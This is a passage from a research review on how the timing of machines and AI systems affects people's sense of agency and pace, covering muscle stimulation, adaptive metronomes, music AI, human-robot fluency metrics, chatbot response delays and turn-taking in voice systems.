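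Nagai and colleagues compared ratings with intentional binding, a measure whose validity is disputed. Among 17 people, only a current delivered 20 ms after the release reliably shifted the perceived time of the press, and it also made the press faster, so they chose 20 ms as the best timing. But 20 ms did not stand out in the ratings, whose medians were between 4 and 5 at every delay except 0 ms, where they were lower. At every delay, the medians were below those for a harmless tingle.

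The case for 20 ms is weak even on the binding measure. The average shift was 23 ms, the same as in the tingle condition, where people moved entirely by themselves. With a 60 ms delay it was 31 ms. Neither shift was reliable at these delays, because people's scores varied more than with the tingle. When ten other people used the 20 ms timing in a reaction task, their agency ratings did not differ reliably from those with the tingle. Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate loss of agency.

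*Sense of Agency in Closed-Loop Muscle Stimulation* describes a system with an earlier trigger, the slow build-up in the EEG that precedes a voluntary movement. When the system detects this build-up, it stimulates the finger. People felt more agency than when the current moved them without their intending to move, but less than when they moved by themselves. Detection was imperfect (an F1 score of 0.7, where 1 means no missed movements and no false alarms), so mistimed pulses may explain some of the loss.

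Stimulation by itself does not necessarily weaken the sense of agency. *Moderate Electrical Muscle Stimulation During Voluntary Movement* reports that people kept their sense of agency when a moderate current accompanied a wrist movement they were already making.

### Priming the brain instead

Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025), in *Primed Action*, tried to speed people up without moving them. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces a small current in the brain. They gave a single pulse over the motor cortex, at about 81% of the strength needed to make a muscle respond, intended to make the neurons there easier to activate while still leaving the person to press the key.

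Twelve people made 20 key presses with this priming, 20 with the same pulse over a brain region unrelated to movement (the sham), and 20 with muscle stimulation. The researchers timed the muscle stimulation to make people about as fast as priming did. The results for agency and speed were very different:

- **Agency:** the three conditions differed overall (p < 0.001). Ratings were lower with muscle stimulation than with priming or the sham (p = 0.001 for each). Priming and the sham did not differ reliably (p = 0.19).
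- **Reaction time:** the three conditions did not differ reliably overall (p = 0.097). A further analysis of individual trials suggested that priming saved about 8 ms.

Priming clearly preserved agency better than muscle stimulation, but the evidence that it made people faster is weak. The speed evidence matters because a device that did nothing would also preserve agency.

In this experiment, muscle stimulation lowered agency ratings sharply even though it was not reliably faster than the sham, so being moved may matter as well as how early the movement comes. Tanaka and colleagues give another reason for the low ratings: participants were comparing muscle stimulation only with conditions in which nothing moved them, and ratings shift with such comparisons. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes had included an immediate current, which would have made the later one seem mild. The lead that people tolerate,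 in milliseconds, therefore depends partly on what else they have just experienced.

### From a finger tap to slower decisions

These experiments are good evidence that felt agency falls as the machine's lead grows. The same pattern appeared with different equipment and in different groups, and the researchers controlled the timing within each experiment. How much lead people can tolerate is much less certain, because most groups had between 9 and 18 people, mainly young adults recruited at the researchers' own institutions, and the tolerable lead varied by more than 100 ms between individuals.

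One could extend the threshold to slower actions by treating it as a share of the time a person needs. A lead of 80 ms is 30% of a 267 ms reaction, and 30% of the 516 ms that people needed in the word task would be about 155 ms. The leads in that task were much shorter. Felt agency reached its halfway point when the current came at 327 ms for one kind of answer and 379 ms for the other. (The paper assigns the later time to correct answers, but this contradicts its finding that correct answers preserved more agency, so the labels are probably reversed.) Adding about 100 ms for equipment delays gives touches at 427 and 479 ms, or leads of roughly 90 and 40 ms.

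People took twice as long to respond in the word task, but the lead they tolerated did not double. Perhaps the limit depends on the final stage of preparing a movement, which takes about the same time whether the choice before it was easy or hard. If so, the limit has little bearing on a person who needs ten minutes to check a report. The tasks and equipment differed too much for this comparison to show whether that explanation is right.

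Researchers also know that someone in the tapping task intends to tap, and roughly when. With a slower decision, such as choosing between two replies to an email, the person may not yet have an intention for the machine to anticipate, and seeing the machine's choice could change their mind. They might then claim the choice as their own, although they would have chosen differently if left alone. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes excluded choice from their experiments because people tend to rationalise decisions after making them.

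The method used in these experiments transfers to other settings better than the numerical result does. Researchers could time people's unaided decisions, have a machine act earlier than that by varying amounts, and ask after each action whether the person had caused it. They would also need to record what the person was about to choose and ask separately about feeling rushed, since a scale from "I did not do it" to "I did it" doesn't measure that.

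## Measuring shared timing in rhythm, music and work with robots

In the muscle-stimulation experiments, the current fired at a set moment and the person could not delay it. Partners who keep time together can usually adjust to each other, so researchers need to know who adjusts as well as how far apart in time the partners are. They have worked this out most fully for people tapping a finger to a metronome.

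### Asynchrony and its correction

Asynchrony is the time between a person's action and the partner's event it was meant to coincide with. For tapping, researchers subtract the time of the tone from the time of the tap, so a tap 40 ms after the tone has an asynchrony of +40 ms and a tap 10 ms before it has one of −10 ms. In *Basic Timing Abilities Stay Intact in Patients with Musician's Dystonia*, van der Steen, van Vugt and colleagues (2014) use the mean asynchrony to measure accuracy and its standard deviation, or spread, to measure precision. Both are necessary because someone whose taps are all about 40 ms late has a large mean but a small spread, while someone who alternates between 40 ms early and 40 ms late has a mean of zero but a large spread.

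After each beat, one or both partners can remove part of the last asynchrony, which is called phase correction. Let *T* be the length of a beat, *A* the last asynchrony, *a* the share that the person corrects and *b* the share that the machine corrects. If the person was late, the person shortens the next interval and the machine lengthens its own:

next tap = last tap + T − a × A + noise

next tone = last tone + T + b × A

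Subtracting the second line from the first gives

next asynchrony = (1 − a − b) × A + noise

Suppose a tap comes 40 ms late and the person corrects half of each asynchrony (*a* = 0.5). Without noise, the next beats go as follows.

| Machine's share (b) | 1 − a − b | Asynchrony at successive beats (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 40, 20, 10, 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 40, 8, 1.6, 0.3 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 40, −20, 10, −5 |

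A machine that corrects 30% of a timing error speeds up the recovery. When the machine corrects the whole error, it and the person together remove 60 ms from an error of 40 ms, so the person who was late is now early and both have to correct again.

The same factor determines the spread. If the noise at each beat is independent and has a standard deviation *s*, the spread settles at s / √(1 − (1 − a − b)²). With 20 ms of noise, the spread is about 23 ms for the machine that never adapts, 20 ms for the one that corrects 30%, and 23 ms for the one that corrects everything. A machine that corrects too much can therefore leave a person no steadier than one that never adapts.

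Researchers can set the machine's share but have to estimate the person's. In this model, 1 − a − b is also the correlation between each asynchrony and the next, which is zero when the partners together remove the whole error. Van der Steen and colleagues asked musicians to tap with metronomes that corrected 0%, 30% or 70% of the error, fitted a line to the correlations and found the machine's share at which the correlation would be zero. To estimate the person's share, they subtracted this value from 0.9, which they took as the best total (the simple model would give 1). If the line crossed zero at a machine's share of 0.4, the person's share would be 0.5. This person would do 0.5/0.8, or about 63%, of the adjusting with a machine whose share is 0.3, and all of it with a fixed beat.

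A machine may also keep a tempo that the person would not have chosen. Suppose it never adapts, its beat is 20 ms shorter than the person's own, and the person corrects phase but not tempo. Each beat then makes the person another 20 ms late:

next asynchrony = (1 − a) × A + 20

Someone who starts exactly on the beat and corrects half of each asynchrony is 20 ms late at the next beat, then 30, 35 and 37.5 ms. The lag levels off at 20/0.5 = 40 ms, where the person removes 20 ms at every beat and the faster tempo adds 20 ms. The person never catches up, which is a simple form of being outpaced. The taps may be as regular as ever, so the lag shows in the mean asynchrony but not in the spread. If the machine also corrected 30% of each asynchrony, the lag would shrink to 20/(0.5 + 0.3) = 25 ms.

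Most people can change tempo, so a lasting lag suggests that they cannot go faster or have stopped trying. Fink, Alexander and Janata (2022), in *The Groove Enhancement Machine (GEM)*, put the physical limit for tapping with one finger at one tap every 150 to 200 ms. When tones are more than about 1.8 seconds apart, people react to each tone because they can no longer anticipate it, so the asynchrony mostly measures reaction time.

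### Metronomes that adapt

Fink and colleagues built a metronome that follows the machine's half of this model and tested it in five experiments, with a starting tempo of 120 beats per minute. After each round, participants rated how much they felt "in the groove" and in synchrony, how much they would have liked to continue and how difficult the task was. Difficulty ratings tended to fall as the others rose, so the researchers combined them all into an enjoyment score. In the group experiments, the metronome responded to the average asynchrony of four people. The table compares each level of correction with a fixed metronome.

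| Who tapped, and what they heard | Spread of asynchrony | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people alone; metronome only | 8.1 ms lower at 25%, 6.6 ms lower at 50%; no reliable change at 75% or 100% | Unchanged at 25%; lower at 50% and above |
| 26 people alone; metronome and own taps | About 4 ms lower at 25%, 50% and 75%; near the starting level at 100% | Higher at 25% and 75% |
| 27 groups; metronome only | 6.2 ms lower at 35%, 4.2 ms lower at 70%; no reliable change at 100% | Unchanged at 35%; lower at 70% and 100% |
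| 25 groups; metronome and own taps | 5 to 7 ms lower at 35%, 70% and 100% | No reliable change |
| About 20 groups; metronome and everyone's taps | About 13 ms lower at 35%, 70% and 100% | Unchanged at 35%; lower at 70% and 100% |

The timing results fit the model fairly well. Moderate correction helped in every experiment, and in the three where the benefit disappeared, it disappeared at the highest levels of correction. The groups that improved even at 100% correction also fit the model if their members were correcting less than half of each asynchrony themselves. The overshoot with a machine that corrects everything would then be smaller than the error left uncorrected with a fixed machine.

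People did not always enjoy the task more when their timing improved. Those who tapped alone and heard only the metronome were steadier when it corrected 50%, but they enjoyed the task less. The groups that heard everyone's taps were about 13 ms steadier at 70% and 100% and also enjoyed it less. Judged by asynchrony alone, these settings would have looked like improvements. People probably enjoyed them less because the metronome adjusted too much and left them without a firm beat to follow, which is the opposite of being outpaced.

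Participants also rated how much influence they had over the metronome's pulse. This rating was so weakly related to the others that Fink and colleagues left it out of the enjoyment score. A metronome that corrects 100% gives people the most actual influence over the beat, yet in three of the experiments they enjoyed it less than a fixed one.

Kempf, Maes and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in music-induced interpersonal synchronization and self–other integration*, used a more lifelike partner, a virtual drummer shown to 50 people through a mixed-reality headset. Participants watched it play, tapped along while it kept to its recorded part, and tapped along while it adapted to them without their being told. After each condition, they chose how much two circles representing themselves and the drummer should overlap. They also did a reaction-time task beside the drummer to measure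 how far they treated its actions as relevant to their own. The circles are a direct measure and the task an indirect one, and both are supposed to reflect the same experience, but they did not correlate, and synchronizing with the drummer affected them differently. There is a similar mismatch between ratings and judgements of time.

### Playing music with AI

Musicians notice delays that would go unnoticed in most software. *Designing Neural Synthesizers for Low-Latency Interaction* (Caspe, Shier and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which players of percussion instruments accepted a constant delay of 10 ms between action and sound. A delay of 20 ms made playing significantly worse, and so did a delay of 10 ms that varied by 3 ms either way. An unpredictable delay can apparently be as bad as a constant one twice as long, as the cue-integration account would predict, although the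 players judged the quality of the experience and not their sense of agency.

AI models that process sound often far exceed this limit. Caspe and colleagues analysed RAVE, a model that can make one instrument sound like another during a performance. Collecting and processing blocks of sound takes about 93 ms, splitting the sound into frequency bands adds 12 ms, and a version trained to look ahead in the music has to wait another 566 ms. They redesigned the model, aiming for a delay of 10 ms.

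An AI that plays its own part can avoid some of this delay by planning ahead. *A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (Kim, Brade and colleagues, 2026) reviews 184 systems that make musical decisions in real time alongside a person or another system. One recent example, described in *ReaLJam* (Scarlatos, Roberts and colleagues, 2025), plays chords under a person's melody. The program keeps predicting the melody and plans its chords four beats ahead, and the player sees them falling down the screen towards a keyboard. It can commit to some of these chords and then can't change them. With a four-beat commitment at 120 beats per minute, the player has two seconds' notice of each chord, but the program can't adjust that chord to what they play in those two seconds.

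Six experienced musicians each played ten short performances with the program. Afterwards they answered the question "How much control/agency did you feel during the session?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.7, compared with 4.3 for enjoyment. They were asked to think of the moments when the system was working at its best, so 2.7 may overstate how much control or agency they felt over the whole session. The question also combines two terms, "control" and "agency", that users might understand differently.

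Five of the six musicians felt less in control with an earlier version of the AI that was prone to sudden, unpredictable chords and long silences, and the sixth noticed no difference. Four felt more in control with the metronome on and one with it off, but they split evenly on which they enjoyed more. One player who felt more in control with the metronome enjoyed playing without it more. They also disagreed on whether the AI should commit to its chords in advance. One liked having them chosen "just in time", while another felt that late changes made the AI "step on your toes". Six people are too few to show which setting is best, but their disagreement suggests that some would gladly give up influence over the next chord for time to prepare for it.

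*CrowdForge* (Hopkins, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more drastic loss of control. In two concerts, audience members used their phones to vote on the genre, tempo and instruments of AI-generated music, and on the tone of a live guitarist who improvised over it. The guitarist wrote afterwards, "All the agency is taken away from me... I have almost none." Speed did not cause this, since the audience voted before each seven-minute set. Many voters chose extreme combinations to test the performers. A guitarist in this position could play perfectly on the beat, so measuring asynchrony would not detect this loss of agency.

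When audience members rated which musical choices gave them a sense of agency, only the guitarist's tone, which the guitarist would normally have controlled, scored reliably above neutral. The guitarist still found the concerts rewarding, describing moments when the music came together as "magical" and saying that the odd combinations had pushed them beyond what they would have tried. This is one musician's account, but it shows that someone can report almost no agency and still value the experience.

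### Timing metrics for work with robots

Work with a robot rarely has a beat, so researchers time the gaps and overlaps between actions instead. Hoffman's four timing metrics are still the usual ones, according to *Designing for gender, age & proficiency*, an experiment on people who work with an industrial robot while doing a second task:

- **Human idle time:** the time during which the person is doing nothing.
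- **Robot idle time:** the time during which the robot is doing nothing.
- **Concurrent activity:** the time during which both are working.
- **Functional delay:** the time between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the next.

Researchers usually report each as a share of the total time. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) points out that functional delay can be negative, because a partner who anticipates the next step may start before the other has finished.

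In this invented example, a person places two parts and a robot fastens each of them, which takes 20 seconds in all.

| Seconds | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Places the first part | Idle |
| 6–7 | Idle | Idle |
| 7–10 | Idle | Fastens the first part |
| 10–12 | Starts on the second part | Finishes the first part |
| 12–15 | Continues with the second part | Idle |
| 15–16 | Finishes the second part | Starts fastening it |
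| 16–20 | Idle | Finishes fastening it |

The person is idle for 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 seconds (40%) and the robot for 6 + 1 + 3 = 10 seconds (50%). They work at the same time for 2 + 1 = 3 seconds (15%). At the first of three handovers, the robot starts one second after the person finishes the first part (+1). At the second, the person starts the second part two seconds before the robot finishes the first (−2). At the third, the robot starts on the second part one second before the person lets go of it (−1). The total functional delay is −2 seconds, or −10%.

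A single total combines handovers where the person starts early, and so isn't being rushed, with handovers where the robot reaches for a part the person is still holding and may be outpacing them. The second kind might matter most to the person, so researchers who want to detect it should report the robot's delays separately from the person's.

They should also check whether an early start was correct, because functional delay would be the same whether a robot reached a second early for the right part or the wrong one. *Learning to Assist* (2026), which tests robots controlled by AI models that turn camera images into movements, treats acting too soon as a serious fault in a partner.

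It can be hard to tell when such robots begin an action because they constantly make small movements. *HABIT* (2026) therefore measures synchronization lag, the time between the person finishing a step and the robot reaching its next target. In one task, the two models it compares took an average of about three and six seconds to reach a target after a person's gesture. People working with these robots are more likely to wait than to be outpaced. But the measure counts every reduction in lag as an improvement, even if the robot becomes too quick for its partner.

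### Whether the metrics match felt fluency

Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration*, had 20 people work beside a robot that either did or did not anticipate their movements and plan around them. With the anticipating robot, people finished about 6% sooner and there was about 20% more concurrent motion. They also felt safer and more satisfied with the robot as a teammate. But the anticipating robot also kept further away from them, so better timing may not explain why they preferred it.

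Direct tests of the metrics have been less favourable. Hoffman showed online viewers simulations of a person and a robot taking turns. According to the summary in *MAD-TN* (2019), functional delay correlated most strongly with perceived fluency. Human idle time also correlated with it, but robot idle time and concurrent activity did not. Surprisingly, viewers found the team more fluent when the person was idle for longer. Hoffman speculated that they saw the chance to rest as a good thing.

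Weiss and colleagues did not find this effect in their videos of a real robot. Changing the person's idle time from 73% to 86% of the task did not reliably affect ratings of the team's fluency, although viewers considered the person a more important member of the team when busier. Support for functional delay was also weak, with only slight evidence that viewers found the robot less cooperative when it started late.

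People who work with the robot don't necessarily notice better timing either. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), participants tuned how a robot handed them objects by comparing pairs of settings. Functional delay fell, and most people felt that fluency had improved. But the fluency they reported was barely correlated with the change in their functional delay (−0.09) or with human idle time (0.10). The metrics may show that a new setting is better on average without showing which individuals feel the benefit.

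A sorting experiment with 24 people measured how the timing of work with a robot affected their experience and their heart signals. Participants found the work more fluent and engaging when they and the robot worked simultaneously instead of in sequence, mainly because they spent less time idle. Low-frequency power, one component of heart-rate variability, was also 11.6% higher, and the heart signal became slightly more regular. From these features, a program could predict how fluent the work felt with 90% accuracy and how engaging it felt with 97%. A chest sensor could take such measurements all day without interrupting anyone. However, people who wait less also move more, and movement affects the heart, so the program may partly have detected activity. It would need to be tested on people who are equally active but only some of whom feel rushed.

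Experiments that vary the robot's movement more directly have found small effects, or preferences for a middle setting. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) compares a robot that speeds up during its movement with one that slows down, both near the person and further away. Neither speed profile nor distance reliably affected scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, which were low throughout. However, the experiment changed the style of the movement more than the time people had to respond.

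In *Designing for Difference* (2025), observers judged medium fluency more favourably than strict turn-taking or maximum fluency. The paper suggests that an overly fluent robot can seem dominant or intrusive, and that its speed may not match the pace the person is used to. The observers were not working with the robot themselves, so the result only hints that better scores on timing metrics may eventually stop being better for the person working with it.

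### Why low idle time can mean smooth or rushed work

Suppose a worker needs five seconds to fit a part and one second to check it, and a robot then takes it away. The table shows what happens as the robot returns more often.

| Robot returns every | Worker's idle time | Functional delay | Worker checks the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 2 seconds (25%) | +2 seconds | Yes |
| 6 seconds | 0 | 0 | Yes |
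| 5 seconds | 0 | 0 | No |

Cutting the time per part from eight seconds to six removes a wait, and cutting it further to five removes the check. With that second cut, idle time and functional delay stay at zero and the team finishes 20% more parts per minute. Idle time can't fall below zero, so it stops changing just when the robot begins to outpace the worker.

Timing measures can also miss who sets the pace in real comparisons. *Coordinating Shared Tasks in Human-Robot Collaboration by Commands* compares a robot that runs through a fast fixed cycle with one that acts when the person commands it. Idle times and concurrent activity were nearly the same, although the robot set the pace in the first case and the person did in the second.

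Low idle time can also hide extra work. *Grip-that-there* (2021) found that people were idle less when their task depended on the robot's than when the tasks were separate, and suggested that they were taking extra actions to help the robot finish its part. A robot that needs constant help could therefore produce the same idle time as one that fits smoothly into a person's work.

People are more likely to misread idle time when it becomes a target. *Productivity assessment in multi-human multi-robot manufacturing teams* (Di Matteo, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) reviews idle time as a productivity measure that indicates inefficient coordination. That use is reasonable, but a manager who reduces idle time to zero may also remove the pauses in which people rest, check their work or decide what to do next.

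To distinguish smooth from rushed work, researchers could first time each person's steps when nobody is waiting for them. In the example, the worker takes six seconds at their own pace and five with the fastest robot. The usual metrics don't capture this 17% reduction. Recording which checks the worker performs would show how they saved that second.

Based on the phase-correction model, researchers could also measure how much of a delay the worker and the robot each correct. If the worker falls two seconds behind, takes one second less than usual over the next part, and the robot delays its return by half a second, the worker has corrected 50% of the delay and the robot 25%. A robot on a fixed cycle corrects nothing, so the worker has to make up all the lost time in later steps.

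## Experiments with AI that answers, suggests or bids quickly

A chatbot that answers at once can change the rhythm of a conversation. Unlike a robot that takes a part away from a worker, it doesn't force the person to keep up, because it will wait as long as necessary for the next message. But suppose someone needs 40 seconds to write each message. If a human partner also takes 40 seconds, the person spends half the conversation waiting and can use that time to think. If an AI replies in two seconds, it is the person's turn to act for 40 of every 42 seconds, or about 95% of the time. Few experiments have tested whether people feel this as pressure, and fewer have varied only the AI's speed.

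### Pressure from instant replies

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, had 94 novice counsellors practise by text with three patients played by an AI model. The chats lasted 10, 20 and 10 minutes. After each one, the counsellors rated how hurried or rushed they had felt on a seven-point scale. In the first chat, 45% gave a rating of 5 or more, compared with 31% in the second and 30% in the third. The average rating fell from 3.9 to 3.6 and then to 3.3.

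Louie and colleagues suggest that the counsellors got used to the pace. However, the experiment randomly varied whether counsellors received AI feedback, not how fast the patients replied, so the ratings can't show how much of the hurry came from quick replies. The time limit could have caused some of it, but it doesn't explain the decline because it was the same in the first and third chats. The decline could also be due to the order of the patients, which was the same for every counsellor, as the last patient may have been easier to talk to.

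The more specific evidence comes from recordings and interviews with 16 of the counsellors, half of whom had found the feedback helpful and half of whom were less convinced. One said that the patients' quick replies created "a kind of pressure to respond back". Another felt rushed and asked about something the patient had already explained. A third felt rushed at first but became comfortable with the speed. The paper also cites a remark comparing the counsellor's own speed with the AI's, but elsewhere it quotes the same remark as a complaint that the AI's suggested responses were too long. The interviewers had invited the counsellors to explain their ratings, including the one about hurry, so these comments were not entirely spontaneous. They show that instant replies can make some people feel outpaced, but not how common this is or whether slower replies would help.

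Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States to a chatbot whose first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Each person used it for three tasks, which involved either creating something, such as a slogan, or giving advice, and then answered the NASA-TLX workload questions. On the temporal demand question, which measures how rushed the tasks felt, the groups' average ratings ranged from about 26 to 35 out of 100, with no reliable effect of delay. Delay also had no reliable effect on answers to the other workload questions or on how many prompts people sent.

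This is the best evidence so far against the idea that quick replies make people feel rushed, but the task was undemanding. Participants had no deadline, and writing a slogan with a chatbot involves less pressure than answering a distressed patient. Tan and colleagues asked only the 140 people who had noticed a delay to comment on its effects, so participants had little opportunity to say that replies came too fast.

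The experiment did not vary how fast text appeared once a reply began. In every group, it appeared at 25 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. That is very roughly 19 words a second, several times faster than most people read.

### How people interpret a wait

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, delay affected what people thought of an AI's answers, although the same model wrote them all. People rated replies that came after 2 seconds as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those that came after 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated replies as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). These differences are about 0.3 standard deviations, and the effect on usefulness (p = 0.028) would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the seven qualities that people rated.

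The groups may also have been less comparable than random assignment would make them, because Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% over the target. That margin was 0.4 seconds for the fastest chatbot and four seconds for the slowest, so the rule probably removed more people from the fastest group.

Among those who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, while 14% suspected a technical problem, especially after the longest waits. Only five people, all with the 9-second chatbot, described using the wait productively, for instance to reread the instructions or plan their next question.

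Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear You in Silence*, tried to make a chatbot pause where a good listener would. They studied ten videos of counselling conversations and built one that chose among eight ways of responding. It answered a direct request for advice immediately, waited two or three seconds after someone expressed a rigid belief about themselves, and could wait up to 16 seconds when someone described intense pain. Twenty-five people used this chatbot and another 25 used one that always answered as soon as it could. Both groups discussed a career problem and a relationship problem.

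People rated the chatbot with pauses as smoother, more interactive and more human-like in both conversations. In the career conversation, they also felt that it listened better (5.74 against 5.05 out of 7) and trusted its care for them more (5.45 against 4.73). Two of its users said the slower pace helped them keep up. One no longer had to scroll back to catch up with new messages, and the other had time to read line by line and start typing while the reply was still appearing.

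A minority had the opposite reaction. One participant felt irritated and wondered if the system was malfunctioning. Another thought an intelligent robot should be able to respond quickly, and suspected the status messages were an excuse for slow loading. These people expected a machine to be fast, so they did not interpret its silence as they would a person's.

It is hard to credit the better ratings to the pauses alone, because the chatbot with pauses also had different instructions, told users that it was "reflecting quietly", and sometimes guided them through a breathing exercise. To check for differences in content, Jiang and colleagues used a language model to score how similar the replies were in meaning. Replies from different chatbots were about as similar as replies from the same one. But in the career conversation both scores were only about 0.2, where 1 means identical, so the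 check could easily have missed a difference in warmth. Several rating questions mentioned the response pace itself, and none was about feeling rushed.

People seem less patient when they can compare delays in live conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked with virtual characters that took between 1.5 and 6.5 seconds to respond. A character with the shortest delay was the favourite of 57% of participants, and one with the longest delay was the least favourite of 61%. Random choice would have given 33% in each case. In Tan and colleagues' study, by contrast, a 9-second wait slightly improved opinions of a writing assistant, perhaps partly because each participant experienced only one delay and had no faster version to prefer.

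### Suggestions and bids that arrive while a person is acting

A writing assistant can interrupt a user mid-sentence, while a chatbot normally waits for the user to finish a message. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a short opinion piece about smartphones with an AI that suggested edits and comments. Sixteen people used each version of the AI for this main task and then rated it as a partner, with higher scores being better.

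| When suggestions came | How they appeared | Average partner score |
|---|---|---|
| When the writer asked for them | All at once | 76.3 |
| While the writer was typing | All at once | 64.7 |
| While the writer was typing | A visible AI cursor moved through the text and typed them letter by letter | 77.4 |

Writers scored suggestions that appeared instantly as they typed lower than suggestions they requested (p = 0.01). A visible cursor seemed to reverse this drop, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.05).

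All participants also tried the other two versions on shorter tasks and gave a short interview after each one. Many said suggestions during typing distracted them or made them lose their train of thought. One considered a suggestion unnecessary because "I was gonna write it anyway", which is a case of pre-emption. Others found it efficient to edit as they went, or welcomed new ideas when they were stuck.

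The clearest report of being outpaced came from a writer who felt that the AI's cursor was chasing theirs and thought, "I need to type faster". This is one comment from 48 people, but it was about the version with the highest partner score, so a good partner score doesn't rule out pressure. The moving cursor took longer to deliver a suggestion than the version in which suggestions simply appeared, so the pressure probably came from seeing the AI follow close behind rather than from its speed.

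A live auction puts people under more direct time pressure. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people play 30 rounds against another person or one of two AI agents. Each click raised a player's bid to five points above the highest bid so far. Both players paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the 100-point prize. The player who was behind had ten seconds to bid or concede. Before the auction, the researchers truthfully described the opponent as a human, as a particular kind of AI or as one of two possibilities, or said only that there was "an opponent".

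People responded more slowly to the agents than to human opponents. Their speed was 21.3% lower against an agent trained to play well (p = 0.014) and 14.7% lower against one trained to imitate people (p = 0.08, which is inconclusive). What the researchers had told them about the opponent had no detectable effect on their speed. Those who knew they were or might be facing a human responded 4.3% faster, but the uncertainty range ran from 14% slower to 27% faster, so a moderate effect is still possible.

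Ferraz and Houf designed the agents to bid at a human pace, but the agents were slower than people, with a median of 1.07 seconds per bid compared with 0.68 seconds. Their speed was about 36% lower, and the participants slowed down by roughly half as much. The participants may have been partly matching their opponent's pace, much as people tapping with a metronome correct part of each timing error, so the slowdown doesn't mean that people hesitate when they face a machine. But the agents also followed different bidding patterns, and the timing analysis was exploratory.

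People were no more or less likely to continue when the opponent's last bid had come faster than usual, so the opponent's speed did not seem to push them into bidding. Ferraz and Houf collected no ratings of pressure, and neither agent was fast enough to show what happens when a machine bids before a person can react.

### When work feels easier but takes just as long

If people hardly notice the time they spend working with AI, they may misjudge how fast it is. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, using 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Of the 1,237 participants, 401 predicted how long the tasks would take, and 836 did them either alone or with a chatbot.

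The first group expected AI to save about 69 seconds per task. They predicted the time for unaided work to within three seconds on average, but work with AI took about 58 seconds longer than they predicted. Overall, AI did not reliably save time, although it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. People who used AI still reported less effort, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale.

The chatbot took an average of 2.9 seconds to write its answer, so a faster one would have saved users little time. They spent most of their time writing prompts and dealing with the answers. On one logic problem, people with AI took about 111 seconds longer than people without it. They spent far longer on the chatbot's answer than on writing the prompt, and its explanations tended to be long and hard to follow.

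The lower effort score doesn't show that people felt less rushed, because it averages five answers and only one is about feeling hurried. If that answer got worse by one point and the other four each improved by one point, the average would still fall by 0.6, almost exactly the change that Yu and colleagues found.

### Voice systems that listen while they speak

Timing matters more in speech because a listener can't scroll back. A *turn* is everything one speaker says before the other takes over, including any pauses. The *gap* is the silence between turns, usually a few hundred milliseconds or less in human conversation. *Overlap* is time when both speak. An *interruption* is an attempt to take over before the other person has finished, whether or not it succeeds. Overlap can be harmless, as when a listener says "mm-hm" without wanting a turn. *FLEXI* (2025), a set of tests for voice systems,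 separates such remarks from interruptions, and *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026) argues for judging timing by what the speaker intends.

Newer voice systems are "full-duplex", meaning they listen while they speak. Researchers often test them with Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays recorded or synthetic speech to a system and tracks when it responds. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) and *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describe its main measures. The takeover rate is the share of cases in which the system starts a turn. It should be high when the user has finished and low when the user has only paused. Response latency is how long the system takes to start, and stop latency is how long it keeps talking after the user cuts in.

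The takeover rate during pauses is a direct measure of being outpaced, since it counts how often the machine speaks before the person has finished. Latency is a poor substitute. In *τ-Voice* (2026), three companies' systems handled customer requests under realistic conditions, with these results:

| System | Average latency | Responded when it should | Interrupted the user | Ignored what it should ignore |
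|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| xAI | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |

The Google and xAI systems were equally slow on average, but the xAI system interrupted users four times as often. The fastest system interrupted least. Making a voice system slower would therefore not necessarily stop it from interrupting people.

The simplest voice systems decide that a turn is over when the silence has lasted long enough, so they have to trade interruptions against delay. Suppose that 30 of every 100 pauses within people's turns last more than half a second and eight last more than a second. A system that waits half a second will interrupt during 30 of those 100 pauses. Waiting a full second reduces that to eight but delays every reply by at least a second. A system can do better by using other clues, such as wording and intonation, to predict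 when someone will finish. *TurnBench* (2026) compares 14 systems, the strongest of which detected 84.5% of turn endings, with a median delay of 368 ms.

*CounselPlex* (2026) describes a counselling system on the cautious side of this trade-off. It took over during 6.6% of synthetic pauses and 21.3% of natural ones, the lowest rates in the comparison, but needed about a second to reply. After an interruption, it responded in 1.06 seconds, compared with 0.40 seconds for a general-purpose system. A second of silence might suit someone describing a painful experience, but the results do not include callers' opinions of the delay.

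Some scoring rules reward a system for starting too early. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that Full-Duplex-Bench records a latency of zero whenever the system starts before the user's turn has ended. A system that began every reply half a second before the user finished would get a perfect latency score despite interrupting every time.

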